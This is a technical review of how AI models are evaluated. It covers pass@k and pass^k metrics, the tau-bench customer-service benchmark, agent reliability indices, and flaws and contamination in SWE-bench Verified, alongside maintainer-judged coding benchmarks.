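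Dragoi and colleagues give an extreme case from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems. One set of probability questions had only 30 different answers, and the untrained model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. On a version that differed from the training problems, the untrained model led the trained models at values of τ below 1%, but its score had fallen sharply by the time τ reached 2.5%.

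They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several algorithms, including KL-Cov, which is designed to keep a model's attempts varied. The following are some of the averages over five kinds of OMEGA problem not used in training.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

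The choice of τ can also change which algorithm looks best. On Reasoning Gym, another collection of generated problems, GRPO ranked first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2. But on Cover@0.8 it scored 48.7%, behind KL-Cov (56.3%) and the older algorithm PPO (55.7%).

Cover@tau doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' result. A problem that the base model solves once in 200 attempts counts towards pass@1024 but not towards Cover@0.2. Excluding such a problem makes sense if the success was a guess or if nobody would make 200 attempts, but it would hide a rare solution that was genuine and useful.

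### Which problems models gain and lose

Pass@256 can fall even when a model has learned to solve some new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others. Yuan and colleagues (2026) counted these gains and losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, then sampled 256 attempts at each of 976 test problems. The trained model solved 38 problems that the base model had never solved, and failed every attempt at 152 that the base model had solved at least once.

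Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, so it can seem to gain or lose the ability to solve the problem when nothing has changed. But if an unchanged model solves a problem five times across both tests, all five successes will fall in the later test only about 3% of the time.

Only three of the 38 gains had five or more successes, and a few such cases could occur by chance among hundreds of problems. Of the 152 losses, 32 had five or more successes before training. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so training must have caused a real net loss. The count is much weaker evidence that the model gained anything, although 68 of the 265 problems the base model had never solved had successes at two consecutive checkpoints during training.

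Yuan and colleagues propose overtraining as the explanation. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its success probability is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost always succeed. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 noticeably, but it still concentrates the model's output on a few solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

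To test this, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, leaving more probability for other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They then designed a method that gives most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts and none to problems with four or more. The table compares this method with a form of standard training that puts less weight on right answers.

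| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Standard, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Standard, 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

The weighted method kept most of the gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256. Each row is a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that much of the narrowing comes from the training recipe. They don't establish that the model acquired entirely new abilities, because a model that fails a problem in all eight attempts may still have a 1% or 2% chance of solving it, and the method could have preserved or raised that chance.

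*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a related explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight training attempts will contain no success 92% of the time. Training then rarely reinforces the right solution, while updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make that solution even rarer. Yuan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since 120 of the 152 lost problems had at most four successes in 256 attempts before training, but such problems are also the easiest to lose by chance.

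Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its base version on problems the base model fails to solve in eight attempts. Over three training runs on Omni-MATH, it averaged 29.0% pass@1 and 73.0% pass@256, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. The evidence deserves caution because Zhou counts an average of 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solved but only 201 among all problems, even though the second group should include the first. The averages for the base model and GRPO also match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal place, so they provide little independent confirmation.

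### A theorem and its assumptions

Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that a gain in pass@1 has to lower the success rate on some problem. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. The probabilities add up to 1, so when one strategy gains probability, others lose it. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, the model becomes less likely to solve the problems whose strategy has lost probability.

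For example, suppose that eight problems out of ten can be solved only with algebra, the other two only with geometry, and the right method always works. A base model that picks each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training raises the probability of choosing algebra to 90%, pass@1 rises to 74%, but the success rate on the problems that need geometry falls from 50% to 10%. With ten attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.9% of the problems on average and the trained model 93%. The base model scores higher whenever k is 3 or more.

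The result depends on the strategies being specialized. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can shift towards it without lowering success on any problem. Even when training does lower success on some problem, the base model doesn't always come out ahead at large k. Liu proves that it does when the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. If a strong strategy also works on those problems, the base model may never overtake the trained one.

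Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the theorem partly assumes this, because it fixes the set of strategies and allows training only to multiply their existing probabilities, so a strategy with zero probability stays at zero. The theorem therefore can't answer the question Yue and colleagues raised, which is whether training real models can produce new strategies, perhaps by combining old ones.

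Liu also proves that if a model's strategies are specialized, it can avoid every loss only by giving up the whole gain in pass@1. The weighted method kept a large gain in pass@1 with no overall loss at k = 256, so either gains on some problems offset losses on others or the theorem's assumptions don't hold for that model. Prolonged standard training often makes a model lose some of its rare successes, but these results don't show that reinforcement learning must do so or that it can't add abilities. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about the largest current models.

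### Bayesian estimates and stable rankings

Pass@k can also be an inefficient way to rank models. In work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend estimating each model's success probability with Bayesian statistics instead. Before the test, they treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each question. After c successes in N attempts, the best estimate of p is

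m = (c + 1)/(N + 2),

and its standard deviation is

√(m(1 − m)/(N + 3)).

For two successes in ten attempts, this gives an estimate of 25% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For ten failures in ten attempts, the estimate is 8% instead of zero, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, two successes in ten give a pass@5 of 0.71, which is between the plug-in and unbiased estimates.

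Averaging m over the questions gives a model's score and a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The intervals account for prediction noise but not for the choice of questions.

Hariri and colleagues measured how many attempts it takes to get a stable ranking of models. They ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition problems, resampled the results, and recorded when the ranking settled into the one based on all 80 attempts. On HMMT 2025, this took an average of 44.2 attempts per question with the Bayesian score and about 69.5 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27.1 and about 48.5. Neither method reliably reached a stable ranking on AIME 2025 within 80 attempts.

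The advantage comes from using average accuracy, not from the Bayesian method. When every model makes the same number of attempts, the Bayesian score m increases with average accuracy, c/N, so the two rank the models identically. The comparison also favors both measures because its reference ranking is average accuracy over all 80 attempts. Pass@8 measures the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so its correct ranking may be different. The experiment therefore shows that pass@k is a slow way to find the model with the highest pass@1, but it gives no reason to replace pass@k for measuring the chance of at least one success.

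Ranking models with similar success rates takes many attempts under any method. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts per question, the Bayesian score ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model.

Bayesian estimates can also draw on earlier results, such as those from an older version of the same model. In simulations, this improved rankings when the new model had made only a few attempts. Giving the old results too much weight made the rankings worse when more new data were available.

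### When pass@k fits the question

Pass@k is a good measure of practical success when a fast, reliable checker can examine every attempt, such as thorough tests for a program or software that verifies proofs. Even a small error rate in the checker can make pass@k misleading. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 0.5% of its attempts and the tests wrongly accept 1% of the incorrect programs. Only about a third of the accepted programs will be correct, however many attempts the model makes.

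The value of k should match the number of attempts that someone will pay for. Making 100 attempts at a task costs roughly 100 times as much as making one, so a more expensive model with a higher pass@1 may be the better choice. If nobody can check the outputs, the user has to accept one of them, and pass@1 is closer to the success rate that user will get. Pass^k is the better measure for work that has to succeed every time.

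Pass@k also suits cases where one success is enough, even if most attempts fail. A mathematician needs only one valid proof, and an attacker may need only one working exploit. A model that finds a working exploit in 0.5% of attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 attempts. A safety evaluation that reported only the 0.5% would greatly understate the danger if an attacker could retry easily without alerting the target.

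Developers who want to know what training has changed need results at both small and large k. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends evaluating the two together, because a gain in single-attempt accuracy doesn't by itself mean a model can solve more problems. A fall at large k also needs checking, because the lost successes may have been sound solutions or lucky guesses.

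## Pass^k and the reliability of customer-service agents

Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure along with a benchmark for customer-service agents. Reliability matters for these agents because a customer who asks an airline for a refund usually has one conversation about it. If the agent gets it wrong, it doesn't help the customer that another attempt might have succeeded.

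### A simulated shop and airline

τ-bench (tau-bench) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that read or change a database, for example by cancelling an order. Another language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. Its hidden instructions describe who the customer is and what they want, and the agent has to find this out through conversation.

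In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules don't allow both a return and an exchange on one order. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. The agent should process the return of the bottle and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

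A program compares the final database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any required text. The conversation can take any course as long as both checks succeed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can miss a breach of policy. For example, an agent would still pass if it issued the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm it.

The benchmark's airline tasks test rule-following more than its retail tasks do. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 points on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense.

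τ-bench examines 40 failed retail conversations. Faulty customer instructions caused four of the failures. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or entered a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp in an exchange. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action. For example, one agent exchanged a single item immediately, although the customer had two items to exchange and the policy allowed only one exchange per order. In the rest, the agent completed only part of the request.

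### Succeeding every time

If an agent solves a task with probability p, its pass^k on that task is p^k. Evaluators estimate it from n attempts with c successes as

C(c, k)/C(n, k),

and average over tasks. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n were all successful, and it is zero if there are fewer than k successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 4, it is 70/210, or 0.33. The plug-in estimate would be 0.8⁴, or 0.41. It is too high on average for pass^k, whereas for pass@k it was too low.

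GPT-4o was the best model in the original study. It succeeded in 61.2% of single attempts at the retail tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks, but its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

If GPT-4o had a 61.2% chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would be only about 2%. If it always solved 61.2% of the tasks and never solved the others, its pass^8 would be 61.2%. The observed figure is between these extremes, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks much more reliably than others. Pass^8 alone doesn't show how its success rates varied across tasks. It would be about 22% if GPT-4o always solved 22% of the tasks and had a 50% chance on the rest, but also if it had a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 32% chance on the other half. In the first case, a company could hand over the tasks that the agent always solves, about a fifth of the total, if it knew which they were. In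 the second, it couldn't fully rely on the agent for any task.

Pass^k is also a limited guide to a day's work, because it measures repeated attempts at the same request. If eight customers each bring a request chosen at random from the retail tasks, GPT-4o has a 0.612⁸, or 2%, chance of serving all eight correctly, however its success rates vary between tasks. Its pass^8 is higher because all eight attempts are at the same request.

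Like pass@k, pass^k is a weighted average of Cover@tau, the share of tasks that an agent solves with probability at least τ. Adding up kτ^(k−1) from zero to p gives p^k, so

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights are the mirror image of those for pass@k. In pass^8, 57% of the weight falls on values of τ above 90%, while in pass@8 the same share falls on values below 10%.

Eight attempts are few compared with the thousands of times an agent may handle the same request. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^8 of 92% but a pass^100 of 37%. Passing all eight attempts is also weak evidence of near-perfect performance, since an agent with a 69% chance of success on each would do so about 5% of the time.

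### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran τ-bench on an agent that ended each task without doing anything. It scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks for every value of k. Its airline score was higher than GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Doing nothing also leaves it unchanged, so if the task has no required text, the grading program passes both. The do-nothing agent therefore always passes these tasks and always fails the others, so repeating the tasks doesn't lower its score. Another agent, which recited all the data, scored 40% and 9.6%, because its output also contained the required text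 for a few more tasks.

Knowing when to refuse is part of a customer-service agent's job, so removing these tasks would make the benchmark less realistic. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers report the scores of trivial agents beside those of real ones. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, so GPT-4o's 35.2% is no evidence that it could do an airline agent's work. The retail result is less affected, because even if GPT-4o passed all the do-nothing tasks every time, they would account for only 6 points of its pass^8.

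Errors in the answer key can also lower a good agent's score. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues in 2025 found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent that never matched the faulty answers couldn't score above 52% for any k, however reliable it was.

### Simulated and real customers

The model that plays the customer affects the agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks with different models as the customer. GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have been better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

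They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. These rates came from five runs with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o averaged 45.2%, fairly close to the tasks' 50% average in simulation. The gaps were larger at particular levels of difficulty. GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three runs out of five.

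Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately hard ones. How they chose the tasks probably explains part of the pattern. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably ones that GPT-4o could occasionally do. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, but the 60% comes from only 15 simulated runs, so its standard error is about 13 points.

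The study also found that GPT-4o succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. The difference was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Repeated runs with a simulated customer vary the wording of a request but not the kind of person making it. An agent could therefore have a high pass^k in simulation and still repeatedly fail the same group of real customers.

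### Twelve measures of reliability

In the repeatability study described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues treat repeated success as only one part of reliability. Their study, published at the 2026 ICML conference, uses twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | Weight in the overall index |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs | One third |
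| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded | One third |
| Predictability | Calibration error, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence | One third, using only the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how serious the breaches are | None |

The index excludes safety because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

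The 15 models date from early 2024 to May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers used the 26 airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files. Accuracy rose steadily with release date, while the reliability index rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA.

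The separate measures improved unevenly. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but many still lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. On τ-bench, stated confidence was little help in deciding which cases to pass to a person. For most models, keeping only the most confident cases worked no better than choosing at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

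Newer models broke fewer rules in the τ-bench safety tests. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

### How the definitions shape the result

Outcome consistency is the repeatability measure described earlier, (2p − 1)², on which constant failure scores as well as constant success. Averaged over tasks, it is equivalent to

1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2).

Outcome consistency therefore depends on how much an agent's score falls when it has to succeed twice instead of once. An agent that never succeeds scores zero in both cases, so its outcome consistency is 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has an outcome consistency of only 0.64, even though its pass^8 score is 43% and the first agent's is 0%.

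Accuracy limits the values that outcome consistency can take, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. Outcome consistency can be anywhere between 0 and 1 at 50% accuracy, but it can't be below 0.64 at 90% accuracy.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives overall results for the 15 agents, and the table shows five of these agents. The table's last column estimates pass^2 as accuracy minus 5/16 × (1 − outcome consistency). This is the unbiased estimate for five runs per task if the tracker averages accuracy and consistency over the two benchmarks in the same way.

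| Rank on the index | Accuracy | Reliability index | Outcome consistency | Pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 18% |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 10% |

The least accurate agent has higher outcome consistency than ten of the other 14, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks. Its reliability index is 0.69 and its pass^2 is 10%, compared with 0.85 and 75% for the most accurate agent. The improvement measured from the same runs can therefore be modest or very large, depending on whether the measure counts any repeated outcome or only repeated successes.

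About four-fifths of the difference in the index between these two agents comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.81. Predictability is one minus the Brier score, so it equals accuracy for an agent that always states 100% confidence. Consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. Robustness rises from 0.92 to 0.97 and has little room to go higher. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the index is about 0.92, so more accurate agents tend to be more reliable by this index, but index scores cover a much narrower range than accuracy.

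The do-nothing agent would score well on the index. Suppose it attempts the original airline tasks and always states 38% confidence. Its outcomes, actions and costs never change, and neither failed tools nor reworded instructions affect it, so it scores 1 for consistency and 1 for robustness. Its Brier score is 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.24, so it scores 0.76 for predictability. The average of the three is 0.92, above the best overall score on the tracker.

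Princeton reports that the general trend of slow improvement in reliability held after the scoring formula was corrected and newer models were added. The preprint's formula gave zero to every task without the same outcome in all five runs, while the corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task with four successes in five runs. The trend also held after repairs to the GAIA software, which had allowed agents to find answers in a file stored with the task or on public websites. However, both formulas give full marks for consistent failure, so comparing them doesn't address the main objection.

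### Reliability on longer tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two versions of the agent software, for a total of 23,392 attempts.

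With the simpler software, the average success rate for a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The other version added a notepad for the agent to record what it had learned, but this didn't improve any model's partial-credit score on the longer tasks.

The fall depended heavily on the kind of work. The average partial-credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human working time was a poor guide to how much the agents had to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length might need 15 to 25.

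Most of these results describe single attempts, although the study presents them as evidence about reliability. Its "reliability rank" orders the models by their single-attempt success on the longest tasks. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks, with 94.9% success, but fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. This shows that it was weaker on long tasks, but not that its results varied more from run to run. The study also mislabels GPT-4o's 25% on τ-bench as pass@8, which can't be lower than the model's single-attempt success rate of 61%.

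Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They assume that a task of 30 minutes to two hours is like four short ones in a row, so Qwen3 30B's 75.8% success rate on short tasks predicts 33% on the longer ones, and it scored only 22.2%. Under the same assumption, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral 24B scored 62.6%, against a prediction of 30%. The proposed cause, that one error tends to lead to another, also fits poorly, because at a given overall error rate, clustered errors leave more attempts with no errors, which should raise the success rate.

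They also report that the strongest models' results varied about 2.5 times as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones, while the weakest models' results varied less. They interpret this pattern as a sign of capability, but most of it follows from the average scores, because pass-or-fail results vary most when the average is 50%. For MiniMax M2.5, the fall in average success from 93.9% to 83.2% would by itself increase the variance by a factor of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

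### Is reliability separate from capability?

Accuracy can't replace a measure of repeated success, because two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success, as Models A and B did in the earlier ten-task example. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks.

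Consistency isn't necessarily valuable without success. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a given period under given conditions, so a system that never works has no reliability. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their measures differ from this definition and offer them as a working substitute. They argue that the engineering definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will face or what conditions it will work under. The designers of a benchmark have settled all of these for its tasks, so within a benchmark pass^k is close to the engineering definition, with a number of attempts in place of a period of time.

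The distinction between reliability and capability also depends on the size of the task. If a refund takes ten steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 60% of refunds. If its success rate on each step rises to 99%, it will complete about 90%. Someone who treats each step as a task could call this an improvement in reliability, since the agent could already do every step, while someone who treats the whole refund as the task would call it an improvement in capability.

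Reliability matters more when nobody checks an agent's work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time, but if an airline lets the same agent issue refunds unsupervised, the agent's mistakes will affect customers. The airline can use accuracy to measure how often the agent succeeds on the requests it will receive, and pass^k to measure whether it succeeds every time on the same request. To interpret either score, the airline also needs to check what an agent that does nothing would score. Outcome consistency is more useful for deciding what to do about failures, because if it is high, staff can handle the requests that the agent always gets wrong.

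## Passing tests and doing acceptable work

Code can pass its tests and still be code that no maintainer would accept. This matters most for benchmarks that use real software projects, because readers tend to take the score as the share of real programming work that a model can do.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass unless the patch has broken something else. The model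 never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them to succeed.

The projects' developers wrote these tests for their own solutions, not to grade other people's. OpenAI used the benchmark to track how well its models could act on their own, and found that unfair tests and vague issues could make a model look less capable than it was. It had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 as a more reliable subset, and AI developers were soon routinely quoting their scores on it when they released models.

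### Tests that reject correct patches

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its own results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination.

To check the tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required some detail of the original solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the issue. For example, a fix to the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three separate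 issues, but the model is shown only one of these issues and tested on all three. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a good model often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that solved everything else and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. A model could score higher by guessing the name that a test requires. OpenAI was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because it reviewed problems that the model often failed, and lenient tests make failures less common.

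### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, so it passed partly by using information about Django's later development.

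OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns each, while another model judged how much they revealed. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced details of the issue and of the original fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 supplied the exact change after seeing part of one sentence from the issue. GPT-5 had the original fixes and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for such leaks.

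The examples show that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark therefore goes further than the evidence it published. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of exposure and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

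### False failures and false passes

A grader makes a false failure when it rejects acceptable work and a false pass when it accepts unacceptable work. Let a be the share of a model's work that is acceptable, f the share of acceptable work that the grader rejects, and g the share of unacceptable work that it accepts. The pass rate is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

Suppose a test suite rejects 10% of acceptable patches and accepts 25% of unacceptable ones. Four hypothetical models, each writing 100 patches, would get the following results.

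| Acceptable patches | Acceptable and passed | Unacceptable but passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25% |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 38% |
| 60 | 54 | 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% |

False failures cap the score at 90%, and false passes keep it from falling below 25%. The do-nothing agent's score on τ-bench was a floor of this kind. The range between floor and ceiling is 65 points, so measured differences are about a third smaller than real ones. Going from 20 to 60 acceptable patches out of 100 raises the score by 26 points instead of 40.

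The errors can also cancel. A model with 71 acceptable patches out of 100 gets a pass rate of 71%, which is correct, even though about one in ten of the patches that passed is bad. Anyone who installs those patches without reading them will care more about the bad ones than about the accuracy of the pass rate.

The formula assumes that f and g are the same for every model, and contamination breaks this assumption. A model that has learned the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require, so unfair tests reject its work less often than that of an equally good model that hasn't learned the fix.

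### What maintainers would merge

Whether a pass is false depends on what counts as acceptable work. In an open-source project, maintainers decide this by reading each pull request (PR), a proposal to add a patch, and choosing whether to merge it into the main version of the code.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review patches by five models for 95 issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The models had produced 265 patches that passed the tests, an average pass rate of 56%. Counting only the patches that the maintainers would merge lowers the average to about 21%, which means they accepted fewer than four in ten of the patches that had passed.

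METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduces the gap between their test pass rates and merge rates to 24 percentage points. After this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The 68% human baseline has a margin of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. The gap would be about 18 or 30 points at the two ends of that range, so uncertainty about the baseline can't account for all of it. The comparison with people is less secure, because human developers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, while the models got one attempt and no comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks that better instructions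 could fix many of the problems.

Some of the rejected patches didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, so they are false passes by any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These are false passes only if SWE-bench is read as a measure of mergeable work, because its tests don't check style. The tests also missed improvements in code quality, which METR found to be Claude Sonnet 4.5's main advance over Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 of the 95 issues and Opus 4 on 60.

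METR and OpenAI measured false failures differently, which may help explain why their figures seem to contradict each other. OpenAI examined whether the tests could reject a correct patch. For METR, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, to see whether any were correct, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. A model can fail an unfair test with a patch that is also wrong, so an unfair test doesn't always cause a false failure. OpenAI also concentrated on hard problems, and METR's one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

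METR also found that merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depends on which models the analysis includes, and on one of the three projects merge rates rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well differ in size for current models.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Maintainers can't review every patch by every new model, but they can write down in advance what they would look for. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took this approach in a benchmark presented in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a harder version, released in October. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

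Every task has a rubric of weighted criteria, some of which are blocking. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. A patch that passes every blocking criterion gets a weighted score for the whole rubric. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page describes the previous version's grading as a mixture of hidden tests and maintainers' criteria, which cover correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions.

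Cognition gives its models less complete instructions than many coding benchmarks do, and adds criteria for thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent should find and fix both. OpenAI counted something similar as a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked for things that the issue didn't mention. Cognition justifies its criteria by saying that an agent can infer the requirement from the prompt and the code. An agent could infer that it should fix a second copy of the same bug, but not that it should fix two unrelated SymPy issues, and somebody has to judge the cases in between.

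The new version separates models much more widely than the old one.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

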